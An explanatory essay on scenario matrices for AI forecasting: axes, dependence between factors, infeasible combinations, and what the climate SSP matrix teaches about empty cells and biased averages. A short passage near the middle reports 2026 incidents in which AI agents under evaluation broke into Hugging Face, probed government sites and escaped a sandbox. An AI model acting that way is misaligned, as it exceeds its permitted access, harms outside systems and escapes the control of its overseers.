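# Scenario sets for AI forecasting: independent axes and infeasible combinations

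## Scenarios, axes and the combinations they produce

A scenario describes one way the future could go. Governments, companies and research groups write scenarios to test plans. A planner asks how a policy that looks sensible today would fare if the described future arrived. In work on artificial intelligence (AI), scenarios usually cover how capable the systems become, how quickly, and what governments do about it. Most studies develop several scenarios, and the few they finally present are the scenario set.

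A common way to build a scenario set is to pick a few uncertain factors, give each a few possible values and combine them. This is quick, and an outsider can see where each scenario came from. But the factors affect one another, so some combinations may describe futures that cannot happen. For example, a limit on computing power affects how fast computing power can grow.

### Scenarios and forecasts

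A forecast puts a probability or a date on an outcome. If the forecast is "a 20 per cent chance by 2030", anyone can score it after 2030 along with the forecaster's other predictions. A scenario need not have a probability. Its purpose is to show planners what they would wish they had prepared, and a scenario that describes a breakthrough in 2028 may still do that if the breakthrough comes in 2031. The two overlap, since some writers attach probabilities to their scenarios, and a scenario written without any view of what is likely or possible is of little use to a planner.

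AI planners use scenarios largely because forecasts disagree so widely. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute. They define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. In a 2023 survey they cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two targets that sound alike.

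Definitions account for some of the disagreement but not all of it. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They sort expert opinion into three camps:

- "Scaling maximalists" expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, mainly from applying more computing power to current methods.
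- "Paradigm shift advocates" think that current methods need further inventions, and their dates run from the 2030s to the 2050s or later.
- "Economic skeptics" may accept an early date for the technology but expect the economy to change slowly, in the 2040s or after.

Averaging the three would give a date nobody has a reason to believe. Track records could not settle the question either, because no forecast of AGI's arrival had resolved when the review came out.

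The review recommends using forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools" rather than as point estimates to optimise around. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a conflict over Taiwan, for which they want comprehensive planning even if it seems unlikely. On this view, a scenario should be included if it is plausible, consequential and requires preparation. Forecasts help determine what counts as plausible. For example, scenario writers can use the trend in computing power, which the review rates among the more robust signals, to decide what range of growth to cover.

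Scenarios can also improve the questions that forecasters answer. A bare 20 per cent, as Sarma and colleagues point out, tells a decision-maker little about whether a given action would shift the figure. They recommend conditional questions, such as how the expected timeline changes under a different investment or diplomatic scenario. A conditional question takes for granted that one uncertain factor depends on another, and a scenario writer who combines factors freely can easily lose sight of that. (Language models drafted most of the review's prose, which the human researchers then checked and revised. It is a synthesis of published work and offers no new data.)

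The content of a scenario can change the advice people give, so a scenario that could not occur produces advice for a problem nobody will face. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants face a crisis for US national or economic security that is also a signpost on the way to a future transformed by AI. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the participants work out what the crisis implies. According to Sarma and colleagues, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had.

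### Axes, levels and cells

An axis is one uncertain factor that a scenario set varies. AI studies often vary training compute, the total computation used to train a model, and its yearly growth can serve as an axis. A level is one value the axis can take in the study, such as threefold growth a year. A level can also be a category, such as "licensing" on a policy axis. A cell is a combination of one level from every axis. An independent-axis matrix is the full grid of cells, in which each axis varies without regard to the others.

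The number of cells is the product of the numbers of levels. For n axes with k₁, k₂, … kₙ levels,

N = k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ

Two axes with two levels each give 2 × 2 = 4 cells, and five axes with two levels each give 2⁵ = 32. Six axes with five levels each give 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, up from 3,125 with five axes. Reading each of the 15,625 cells for one minute would take about 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, not including time to test a plan against any of them.

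Studies usually present three to five scenarios, because someone has to turn each one into a story with causes and actors, and planners then have to work through it. The RAND exercises gave participants one scenario at a time. RAND has also published a set of eight, which is large, in a study of AGI and world politics that its *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) announced.

Anyone who starts from more than a few cells therefore has to select among them, as the UK government did when it wrote its AI scenarios. A study can choose four cells from a grid of 32 in 35,960 ways, and two teams with identical axes could publish sets that share no scenario.

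A study may keep an infeasible cell, meaning one that cannot occur. The study has to state which sense of "cannot" it means, since the senses range from logical contradiction to lack of time. In a set of four scenarios, one infeasible cell takes up a quarter of the set. A study may also discard a cell that looked odd but could have occurred. This error is probably harder to notice, because readers of the finished study never see the discarded cell.

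### Two traditions

The better known of the two traditions comes from business planning and usually works with two axes. SRI's *Scenario planning* traces scenario planning to Herman Kahn, a Cold War futurist at RAND, and counts SRI, a research institute, among the first to formalise it for companies and governments. The oil company Shell ran its first exercise in 1967. Its chief scenario planner, Pierre Wack, later claimed that the scenarios of 1972 had allowed Shell to foresee the oil price rise of 1973–74. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on Shell's scenario archives, treats that claim as part of a myth. Wack's disciple Peter Schwartz took scenario planning to a consultancy, Global Business Network, in the 1980s. The two-by-two matrix is part of that consultancy's approach, and FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty*, a workshop guide, sets out the steps. Participants list the forces that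 drive change and rank them by importance and by uncertainty. They take the top one to three, usually two, and treat each as a continuum between extreme poles. Two crossed axes give four quadrants, and participants write a story for each. FoAM allows more axes but warns that people find them difficult to keep in mind. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* recommends the matrix for checking that a policy is robust across a range of environments. The method severely reduces the list of forces at the start, which, as Libarynth's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach* acknowledges, can create tension among the participants. Planners also dispute whether crossing two axes in this way is sound.

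The other tradition begins with many axes. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed it from the 1930s onwards as a general method of research, which Voros (2017) describes in *On a Morphology of Contact Scenario Space*. The analyst tries to list every dimension of a problem and every value each dimension can take, so as to examine all the combinations, including those nobody would have thought of unprompted. Zwicky's "parameters" and "values" are the axes and levels defined above, and a "configuration" is a cell. The whole grid is sometimes called a Zwicky box. Zwicky set no limit on the number of parameters, but Russell Rhyne later adapted the method to allow only six or seven, so that an analyst could still grasp each configuration as a whole. Voros follows Rhyne and uses seven parameters, with two to six values each, to map the ways in which humans might discover extraterrestrial life.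 Even with only two values each, seven parameters would produce 128 cells.

Zwicky's followers accept that a box of this kind contains inconsistent combinations, and they normally remove these before going further. Voros removed none in advance. He reasoned that his subject was uncharted and that its parameters might be related in ways nobody yet knew about, so he preferred to reject individual configurations later, on closer examination. Some of this caution applies to AGI, which is also without precedent. But Voros also asks that parameters be "as independent and mutually-exclusive as possible", and AI planners can rarely meet that condition because the factors that interest them most, such as compute, regulation and capability, depend on one another.

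### An example with 27 cells

A small example illustrates the difficulty. It has three axes with three levels each and a four-year horizon. The levels are round values, chosen to make the methods easy to follow, and are not predictions.

| Axis | Low or loose | Middle | High or strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of training compute | 1.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 5 times a year |
| Policy | no binding limit | licensing | enforced cap on training compute |
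| Capability after four years | modest | equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | above experts at nearly all cognitive tasks |

Differences in yearly growth compound quickly. After four years, training compute has multiplied by about 5 if it grows 1.5 times a year (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), by 81 if it grows 3 times a year, and by 625 if it grows 5 times a year. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for frontier models, the most advanced of their time, has grown roughly four to six times a year since 2010. The top level thus continues the recent trend, the middle level is a marked slowdown, and the bottom level is a much sharper one. No level represents an acceleration, so no combination in the grid covers a future in which compute growth speeds up.

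On the policy axis, "no binding limit" means that whatever rules exist do not restrict training. Under licensing, developers need official permission for the largest training runs. An enforced cap is a legal ceiling on training compute that authorities can make developers obey.

The capability axis describes how capable the systems eventually become. "Modest" means that they remain uneven, excellent at some tasks and worse than most people at many others. The middle level is close to one of Sarma and colleagues' definitions of "high-level machine intelligence", which requires a system to match the typical person in most occupations. The highest level resembles their "Top human-Expert Dominating AI", which matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

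Three axes with three levels each produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. A fourth three-level axis, such as how widely firms adopt the systems, would raise the number to 81. Even with 27 combinations, there are 17,550 ways to choose a set of four scenarios.

One of the 27 combinations has fivefold growth, an enforced cap and capability above the experts. Although a cap is meant to stop compute from growing, the growth and the cap are compatible if the cap is high enough to allow a 625-fold increase. The word "cap" alone doesn't specify a level.

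The cell with 1.5-fold growth, no binding limit and capability above the experts is consistent as worded, but it requires an enormous gain in capability from about five times the compute. Someone who expects great advances in algorithms might accept it, but a scaling maximalist, who thinks algorithms matter much less than compute, would find it hard to believe.

A scaling maximalist would also want to delete the cell that combines fivefold growth, no binding limit and only modest capability. But the more sceptical paradigm shift advocates expect roughly this future, so excluding it as impossible would mean taking a side in the dispute that led planners to use scenarios.

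The feasibility of other cells depends on timing, for example whether a government with no licensing system today could pass one, staff it and apply it early enough to make a difference within the four years. The number of feasible cells among the 27 is still unsettled because it depends on the answers to such questions.

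## What it means for two axes to be independent

Whether a cell among the 27 can occur depends on how its levels affect one another. Voros wanted independent parameters because they open up the largest range of combinations, though he called the parameters of such a grid "quasi-independent". "Independent" can mean at least three things:

- Two axes are separable if an analyst can define each one without mentioning the other.
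- They are causally independent if changing one leaves the other alone.
- They are probabilistically independent if the chance of every cell is the product of the chances of its levels.

A planner who checks for one of these cannot assume the others.

### Separable axes

Training compute and capability are separable axes because each can be defined without the other. Training compute is a count of arithmetic operations, and a developer can measure capability by which tasks a system completes. The axes would not be separable if a study measured capability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, comes close to this in the background to its 2025 AI scenarios, where it combines growth in compute with growth in algorithmic efficiency and calls the result an "effective capability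 gain". An axis on that measure would rise with compute by definition, even if the extra compute did not change what the systems could do.

Overlapping definitions create a correlation without cause and effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the general form using three unrelated quantities X, Y and Z, with U defined as X + Y and W as Y + Z. U and W tend to rise and fall together because both contain Y, although neither affects the other.

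Careful wording can often remove overlap between axes. One of Voros's axes describes the sign that reveals extraterrestrial life. He gave it only two values, electromagnetic and physical, to keep it as distinct as he could from his other axes. He counted a distant spacecraft seen through a telescope as physical because the light only carries information about the spacecraft.

In the 27-cell example, the policy and compute axes are not fully separable, because one policy level is an "enforced cap on training compute". The overlap does little harm, since a high cap still allows fast growth. If the level had instead been "a law that holds compute growth below twofold a year", combining it with fivefold growth would have been impossible by definition.

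### Cause and correlation

Separable axes may still affect each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to check by imagining an intervention, in which something from outside sets one variable, overrides whatever normally determines it and leaves the rest of the system alone. In a randomised drug trial, for example, a coin flip decides who takes the drug, so patients' education and insurance no longer affect who takes it. For compute and capability, suppose a developer received ten times the computing power, with its staff and algorithms unchanged. If its next system would be more capable, the axes are separable but not causally independent.

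Axes that are causally independent can still be correlated, because they may share a cause. A falling barometer often precedes a storm but doesn't cause it, since a drop in air pressure causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) also gives an example with numbers. The leading man and leading lady of a theatre troupe usually eat at the same restaurants. On one night in ten the food is bad, and each actor then has an 80 per cent chance of falling ill. On other nights the chance is 10 per cent. Each actor is ill on 17 per cent of nights (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1). If their illnesses were probabilistically independent, both would be ill on 2.9 per cent of nights (0.17 × 0.17). Both are in fact ill on 7.3 per cent of nights (0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01), though neither infects the other.

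Taiwan's chip factories are a common cause of this kind for AI. A war over the island could cut the supply of advanced chips to both American and European developers. In a study with a separate compute axis for each region, compute would then fall on both axes at once, even if developers in the two regions had no effect on each other.

Two axes can also be causally linked without being correlated. Suppose a compute cap lowers capability directly but also pushes developers to find better algorithms, which raise it. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the probability of each capability level would be the same with or without the cap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof that, in linear models, only a vanishingly small share of possible parameter values produces exact cancellation. Control systems, however, are designed to come close to it. A heater with a good thermostat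 runs much more in winter than in autumn to keep a room at the same temperature, so heating and room temperature are almost uncorrelated. A regulator that tightened its rules whenever capability rose could hide the effect of those rules in the same way.

Causes and correlations therefore need different tools. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, describes causal mapping as a way to find out what influences what. For correlations, it describes cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how likely each event is, taking into account the effects of other events.

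### Correlation in a four-cell matrix

Suppose two axes have two levels each, high and low, and every level has a probability of one half. Let r be the correlation between them, which runs from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always the same). If p₁ and p₂ are the separate chances of "high" on each axis, then, as *regcorr* (2026), the description of a statistics package, sets out,

P(both high) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

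With p₁ = p₂ = ½, the first term and the square root are both ¼, so each matching cell (both high or both low) has probability (1 + r)/4. The two cells where the first axis is high must add up to ½, so each mixed cell has probability (1 − r)/4.

| Correlation r | Each matching cell | Each mixed cell | Effective number of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 32.5% | 17.5% | 3.7 |
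| 0.5 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 5% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 2.0 |

The last column is one divided by the sum of the squared cell probabilities, or 4/(1 + r²). Economists use the same calculation to count the effective competitors in a market that a few firms dominate. At r = 0.8, the matching cells take 90 per cent of the probability, so only two of the matrix's four futures are likely. A planner may still want to include a 5 per cent cell if its consequences would be grave. But if every quadrant gets equal space, readers may treat a 5 per cent future like a 45 per cent one.

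The same problem arises in workshops that don't use numbers. *The Scenario Planning Matrix*, an account by the consultancy Serious Insights of its own method, draws on a project about the future of learning for the University System of Georgia. One uncertainty was the path learners would take, from traditional to open-ended, and another was measurement, from standardised testing to individual assessment. Any traditional story was likely to include standardised tests, even though the two uncertainties seemed to be different subjects. Serious Insights warns that if a team uses such a pair as its two axes, the quadrants will contain similar stories. It recommends grouping the uncertainties that drive the same story and using the broadest as a single axis. In the 2x2 guide from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), teams also consider which drivers are interdependent before they choose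 two.

The formula needs care when levels are not equally likely, because the correlation then cannot take every value from −1 to 1. *motifDiverge* (2014), a paper on comparing DNA sequences, gives the limits. Suppose an enforced cap has a 10 per cent chance and capability above the experts has a 50 per cent chance. The correlation between them must then lie between −0.33 and 0.33. At −0.33, which a planner might mistake for a weak link, the cell that combines them has a probability of zero.

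Two axes can also have a correlation of zero without being independent. *Measures of Variability for Bayesian Network Graphical Structures* (2010) proves that two variables with two levels each are independent if and only if they are uncorrelated, but this does not hold for three levels, as in the 27-cell example. Suppose another factor is high at both extremes of an axis and low in the middle. If the extremes are equally likely, the correlation is zero even though the axis completely determines the factor.

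Checking axes two at a time can also miss infeasible combinations. Suppose two axes record the results of two fair coin tosses, and a third records whether they match. Any two of these axes are independent, but only four of the eight combinations of all three can occur. Two heads, for example, can't occur with "no match".

Researchers who design test scenarios for self-driving vehicles must decide how often each combination of weather, road, light and traffic should appear. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that traffic is typically lighter at night and that fog may be limited to certain regions or seasons. Multiplying the separate probabilities would therefore give the test set too many of some combinations and too few of others. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026)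 adds that assuming independence without justification can exclude plausible combinations as well as include implausible ones.

If nobody knows the correlations, the driving paper recommends a sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation under different assumptions to see how much the answer changes. Another option is to estimate the correlations. *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions* (Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki, 2025) requires a correlation between every pair of factors, taken from data or expert judgement. Ten factors require 45 such estimates (10 × 9 ÷ 2), any of which can be wrong.

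### Compute, policy and capability

No pair of axes in the 27-cell example is causally independent. Compute affects capability because it lets developers train larger models on more data and run more experiments, but a given level of capability doesn't require a fixed amount of compute. The Centre for Future Generations points to DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o of the time with a fraction of the training compute. Capability also affects compute, because better models attract investment, which pays for more hardware.

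Policy can limit compute. An enforced cap would do so directly, and US export controls have already cut China off from AI chips made in Taiwan. In the example, policy affects capability mostly by limiting compute.

The effect of capability on policy is less clear. If progress is slow, the Centre for Future Generations expects little beyond national or regional regulation, because governments will not feel enough urgency. If progress is fast, it thinks governments might impose strict rules for fear of losing control, join with companies to build military systems, or fail to act in time. The same level of capability could therefore occur with either the strictest or the loosest level on the policy axis, and even the sign of the correlation is debatable.

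Some evidence comes from 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned training run was also on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links the slowdown to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment used for testing. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the broader reason that capabilities had accelerated and the company had committed to step in when they began to outpace its safety work.

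OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reported the pause as more accounts emerged of agents going rogue, and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted it as the second in three months. That month President Donald Trump rejected binding limits on AI. According to Axios, he said the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president.

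More capable and less controllable systems did lead to restraint, but by a company. The US government stayed at "no binding limit" on the example's policy axis. The pauses belong on the compute axis, where a short one has little effect. If compute grows fivefold a year and a pause stops that growth completely, a two-week pause lowers the four-year increase by about 6 per cent. Developers would have to pause for about 15 of the 48 months to fall from the top level, a 625-fold increase, to the middle level, an 81-fold increase. Competitors may also carry on during a pause, as the title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests.

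Capability does affect restraint, but how strongly is very uncertain. Evidence from one company and one government in a single year gives no basis for preferring a correlation of 0.5 to one of 0.1. It is still a reason to keep the scenarios that combine high capability with no binding limit, which a planner might otherwise have deleted on the assumption that governments would react.

### Axes that someone can set and axes that are outcomes

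A government can set a compute cap by passing a law and enforcing it. Nobody can set capability directly, because developers choose the compute, data and algorithms and learn how capable the system is after they build it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a gas grill to illustrate the difference between independent and dependent axes. Four variables are set from outside the model: whether the gas is on, the position of the knob (off, low, medium or high), whether the cook presses the igniter and whether there is meat on the grill. These determine the flame and the state of the meat. Crossing the knob with the igniter gives 4 × 2 = 8 combinations, all of which the cook can produce. Crossing the knob with four states of the meat (raw, rare, medium and well done) gives 16 combinations, of which only seven can occur. If the gas is on, the igniter is pressed and there is meat on the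 grill, the low setting gives rare meat, medium gives medium and high gives well done. If any of these conditions is missing or the knob is off, the meat stays raw. Well-done meat with the knob at low would require someone to interfere, for instance by pouring kerosene into the grill.

Most of the difficulty with the grid comes from crossing an input with its result, as happens with compute and capability. The scenario writer fixes both, and everything in between has to fit. If compute growth and policy fully determined capability, each of their nine combinations would lead to a single capability level, and at most 9 of the 27 cells could occur. The real number is probably higher, because capability also depends on things the example leaves out, above all algorithms. In the cell with 1.5-fold growth and capability above the experts, better algorithms make up for the low compute growth.

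Whether an axis is settable depends on who is planning. A developer decides how fast its compute grows, within its budget and chip supply, but for a government that growth is an outcome it can restrain by law. Aalto and colleagues require every factor in a scenario to be outside the planning organisation's control. A government following this rule would treat its own compute cap as a plan to test in each scenario, not as an axis. A company would keep the cap as an axis because it cannot write the law.

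Feedback blurs the line between inputs and outcomes, even for a single planner. Compute becomes partly an outcome of capability if a developer stops training because of what its systems have done, and so does policy if a legislature passes a cap after an accident. A scenario writer can still avoid the worst problems by choosing levels only for the inputs, including algorithms, and working out capability from them.

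## What makes a combination infeasible: lessons from the climate scenario matrix

Researchers who cross an input with its result in a scenario matrix have to decide which cells to delete. Calling a cell "infeasible" can mean four things, each needing its own kind of evidence: the cell contradicts itself, it breaks a known causal or physical limit, a particular model finds no solution for it, or the researchers think it unlikely or unwelcome.

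### Four claims about a cell

A cell is self-contradictory if its levels cannot all be true as worded. Suppose the 27-cell example set its enforced cap at ten times the compute of today's largest training run. With fivefold growth a year, the largest run would pass that level after about 17 months, so it would have to be both under the cap and over it. An analyst can delete such a cell without knowing anything about AI. Rewording the levels may also remove the contradiction, since a high enough cap is compatible with fivefold growth.

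Other cells make sense as worded but conflict with what people know about the world. Suppose the example had a fourth axis for the electricity a developer can use in one training run, with "no more than today" as one level. Combining that level with fivefold annual growth would require chips to do 625 times as much computation per unit of electricity after four years. If they became ten times as efficient, the run would still need more than 60 times as much electricity. Deleting this cell relies on an estimate of how fast chips can improve, which the study should publish so that readers can dispute it. Many limits of this sort depend on the time available, since a country may be able to build a power station in ten years but not in two.

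A model can also fail to produce a cell. Take a very simple model in which capability depends only on compute and the highest level requires a 50-fold increase. Growth of 1.5 times a year gives only a fivefold increase in four years, so the model finds no solution for the three cells that combine this growth with capability above the experts. Now let algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute grows 4.5 times a year, or about 410-fold in four years, and all three cells become feasible. The world is the same in both cases, so a study that reports these cells as infeasible has to say which model it used. (Real models of AI progress are more elaborate, but the same caution applies to them.)

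The weakest claim made against a cell is that it is unlikely or unwelcome. A legislature might pass a cap on capability after one bad accident, and the cap might be the reason capability stayed modest. The cell that combines an enforced cap with modest capability may still look unlikely, because few governments would put political effort into restraining unimpressive systems. A cell might be unwelcome because a ministry would prefer not to publish a scenario in which its own licensing scheme fails.

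Analysts can easily present a judgement of this kind as something stronger. "A cap is inconsistent with modest capability" sounds like logic. "Governments cannot act that quickly" sounds like a causal limit, though the speaker may only mean that they probably won't. The judgement is harder to notice when it is an input to a model. If an analyst doubts that any government will cap compute before the fourth year and enters that doubt as an input, the model will find no solution for any cell that needs an earlier cap. The analyst can then truthfully report that those cells were infeasible in the model. Climate research is a good place to see how this happens, because its modellers have published their assumptions and their failed runs.

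### A grid of societies and warming

Climate researchers published the design of their scenario matrix in 2014. One axis has five accounts of how societies might develop this century, called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). They cover population, economic growth, inequality, technology and other such factors. The other axis is radiative forcing in 2100, which measures how far human activity has upset the balance between the energy the Earth receives from the sun and the energy it sends back to space. The unit is watts per square metre (W/m²), and a higher number means more warming.

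Forcing depends partly on how societies develop, so the two axes of the matrix are not independent. The designers dealt with this by leaving climate policy, and any damage from climate change, out of the pathways. To fill a cell, a modeller adds policy, in practice a price on carbon emissions, and adjusts it until forcing meets the cell's target. A cell is infeasible in the model if no price the model allows meets the target. AI forecasters could use the same method by fixing compute growth and capability, then working out how much algorithms would have to improve.

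The designers assumed that very different societies could produce the same forcing. They had some evidence, since earlier scenarios with climate policy showed very little correlation between forcing and individual drivers such as population. But they did not expect to fill every cell of the matrix. For example, a society that adopts clean energy for its own reasons might never produce a forcing of 8.5 W/m².

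Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios*, gives typical forcing levels for each pathway without climate policy:

| Pathway | Kind of world | Forcing in 2100 without climate policy |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | green growth and global cooperation | about 5 W/m² |
| SSP2 | past trends continue | about 6.5 W/m² |
| SSP3 | rivalry between regions | about 7 W/m² |
| SSP4 | deep inequality within and between countries | about 6.5 W/m² |
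| SSP5 | rapid growth powered by fossil fuels | about 8.5 W/m² |

Only SSP5 typically reaches a forcing of 8.5 W/m². Climate policy lowers forcing and nothing in the design raises it, so the other four cells at that level are usually empty. IIASA's *SSP Study Protocol*, the Austrian research institute's instructions to the modelling teams, allowed for empty cells. The teams applied the targets of 6.0, 4.5 and 2.6 W/m² to each pathway only "if applicable", and added an intermediate target of 3.4 W/m².

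Cells at the bottom of the grid, by contrast, are empty because the model cannot cut emissions far or fast enough. This is partly due to another set of inputs, the shared policy assumptions, which specify when climate policy starts and which countries take part. For instance, the designers thought it unlikely that every country would join a climate agreement in a world that had fragmented in other ways. This political judgement is set as an input before the model is run.

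### Six models and a target of 1.9 watts

In *Scenarios towards limiting global-mean temperature increase below 1.5°C* (2018), Rogelj, Popp and colleagues tested the lowest forcing level in the matrix. This level, 1.9 W/m² in 2100, gives about a 66 per cent chance that warming in that year will be below 1.5°C. Six teams each used their own integrated assessment model, a computer model that links the economy, technology and their consequences in one set of equations. The teams kept the model versions and assumptions from their earlier work on the SSPs, apart from small updates to two models.

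The table shows the results, compiled from the supplement to the study. "Skipped" means the team did not try because its model had already failed to reach the easier target of 2.6 W/m². A dash means the team did not model the pathway for this study.

| Model | When a run counts as infeasible | SSP1 | SSP2 | SSP3 | SSP4 | SSP5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM/CGE | solver finds no solution | solved | solved | skipped | failed | failed |
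| GCAM4 | solver finds no solution | solved | solved | – | failed | solved |
| IMAGE | none of 64 emission profiles meets the target | solved | failed | skipped | – | – |
| MESSAGE-GLOBIOM | optimisation solver finds no solution | solved | solved | skipped | – | – |
| REMIND-MAgPIE | optimisation solver finds no solution | solved | solved | – | – | solved |
| WITCH-GLOBIOM | solver finds no solution | solved | failed | failed | solved | failed |
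| **Solved / attempted** | | **6 / 6** | **4 / 6** | **0 / 1** | **1 / 3** | **2 / 4** |

Six models and five pathways make 30 combinations. The teams attempted 20 and solved 13. They skipped three under SSP3 and did not model the other seven, either because a model was unsuited to the pathway or the team lacked time or resources. These seven gaps are not evidence about whether the target is feasible, but they would look the same as failures in a table that showed only the solved runs.

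The definition of infeasible also differs between models. In five of them, a run is infeasible if the solver, the program that searches for values satisfying all the equations, finds no solution. This definition does not distinguish between runs that have no solution and runs where the solver missed one. In IMAGE, a module tries 64 emission profiles, and the run is infeasible if none of them meets the target.

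IMAGE's failure under SSP2 was a fairly near miss. According to Rogelj and colleagues, the lowest forcing it could reach was 2.15 W/m², with a carbon tax that peaked at about $1,000 a tonne in 2100. It would have met a target of 2.2. The label "infeasible" doesn't show how close a model came, and would apply equally to one that got no lower than 4.

The models differ on which pathways are harder, so each result depends partly on how the model represents the world. AIM/CGE and GCAM4 met the target under SSP2 and failed under SSP4, while WITCH-GLOBIOM did the opposite. In IMAGE, fossil-fuel plants are hard to close before the end of their working lives. WITCH-GLOBIOM responds comparatively little to climate policy because it leaves limited room for structural change in the economy.

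Feasibility also depends on the pathway. Under SSP4, governments have limited control over tropical deforestation, and in at least one model the resulting emissions put the target out of reach. SSP5 combines very high energy demand with advanced technology, so meeting the target depends largely on whether enough carbon dioxide can be removed from the air in a given model. SSP3 has high population growth, slow technological progress and little protection of forests.

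Some of the obstacles are political judgements. Effective global climate policy starts in 2020 under SSP1, but policy remains fragmented until 2040 under SSP2 and until 2050 under SSP3. People chose these dates to fit each pathway's story, rather than calculating them with a model, and the dates helped to cause failures recorded as "no solution". A future that someone considers unlikely can therefore end up in a table as infeasible. Rogelj and colleagues list the assumptions beside the results, so a reader can trace the failures back to them. Someone who reads only that no model could combine SSP3 with 1.9 W/m² might think the result reflects technological limits alone.

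### What an empty cell shows

An empty cell means that a particular version of a model did not meet a given target under a given set of assumptions. Planners can use it to see which assumptions clash. If delayed policy and slow replacement of power stations together make a target unreachable, a government that wants to meet the target must change at least one of them.

An empty cell does not show that a future is impossible, because the models left out several ways to remove carbon dioxide, including machines that capture it directly from the air and crushed rock that absorbs it. A model that included them might fill some of the empty cells. Rogelj and colleagues also point out that real change can be faster than modeled change. Renewable energy became cheaper than in even the more optimistic scenarios from 20 years earlier.

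A model can also fill a cell that may be out of reach in practice, because the solved runs assume broad social acceptance, growing cooperation between countries and little political inertia. All six models solved SSP1 at 1.9 W/m², for example. Across their runs, median greenhouse gas emissions fell by 44 per cent, from 50 billion tonnes in 2020 to 28 billion in 2030. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, report that critics have questioned the plausibility of this scenario, and that many low-emission paths from the same generation no longer match the trends of the 2020s. They add that some overshoot of 1.5°C now seems unavoidable.

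If an AI team's model cannot produce a combination, the team could report the closest result it reached and the assumption that prevented the model from getting closer, rather than leave the cell blank. It could separately mark any cells it never tried.

### Averages over the runs that worked

Empty cells also distort averages. A failed run produces no cost estimate, so it drops out of the average, and the runs that drop out tend to be those in which the target was hardest to meet. The average can therefore underestimate the cost of stringent climate policy, as Tavoni and Tol warned in *Counting only the hits?* (2010).

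A made-up example with four models shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a weak target costs 1, 2, 3 and 10 per cent of income in the four models, an average of 4 per cent. A strict target costs 50 per cent more in the first three models (1.5, 3 and 4.5 per cent of income), and the fourth model has no solution. The average over the solved runs is 3 per cent. The strict target therefore appears cheaper than the weak one, even though it costs more in each of the first three models and is infeasible in the fourth.

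The results for 1.9 W/m² could lead to the same mistake. Only GCAM4 and REMIND-MAgPIE solved SSP5, and both belong to a group of models that respond strongly to climate policy. The average carbon price was 30 per cent lower than under SSP2 in one model and 5 per cent higher in the other. Two other models found no solution under SSP5, so they produced no price to compare. Someone who looked only at the prices might therefore conclude that a fossil-fuelled world could meet the target about as cheaply as a middle-of-the-road one.

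An average over all 13 solved runs has a similar problem. Six come from SSP1, four from SSP2, two from SSP5, one from SSP4 and none from SSP3. The average therefore gives nearly half its weight to SSP1, the most favourable world, though nobody decided that it was the most likely.

The missing runs matter for Zhang's recent study, which calculates a mean, a median and confidence intervals for how fast carbon emissions per unit of energy fall in 126 published runs from the same six models. With five pathways and six forcing levels (counting "no climate policy" as one), the models could in principle have supplied 180 runs. More runs are missing where targets are stricter. Rogelj and colleagues count 24 runs without climate policy, 23 at 4.5 W/m², 18 at 2.6 and 13 at 1.9 in their supplement.

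Strict targets need the fastest cuts, so the published runs probably have a lower mean speed than a full grid would. The bias can therefore go in either direction, depending on what the study averages. Zhang also finds that about 70 per cent of the runs halve the carbon intensity of energy faster than the European Union did, which took almost sixty years. That figure is a share of the runs that teams were able to produce and chose to publish, not a 70 per cent probability.

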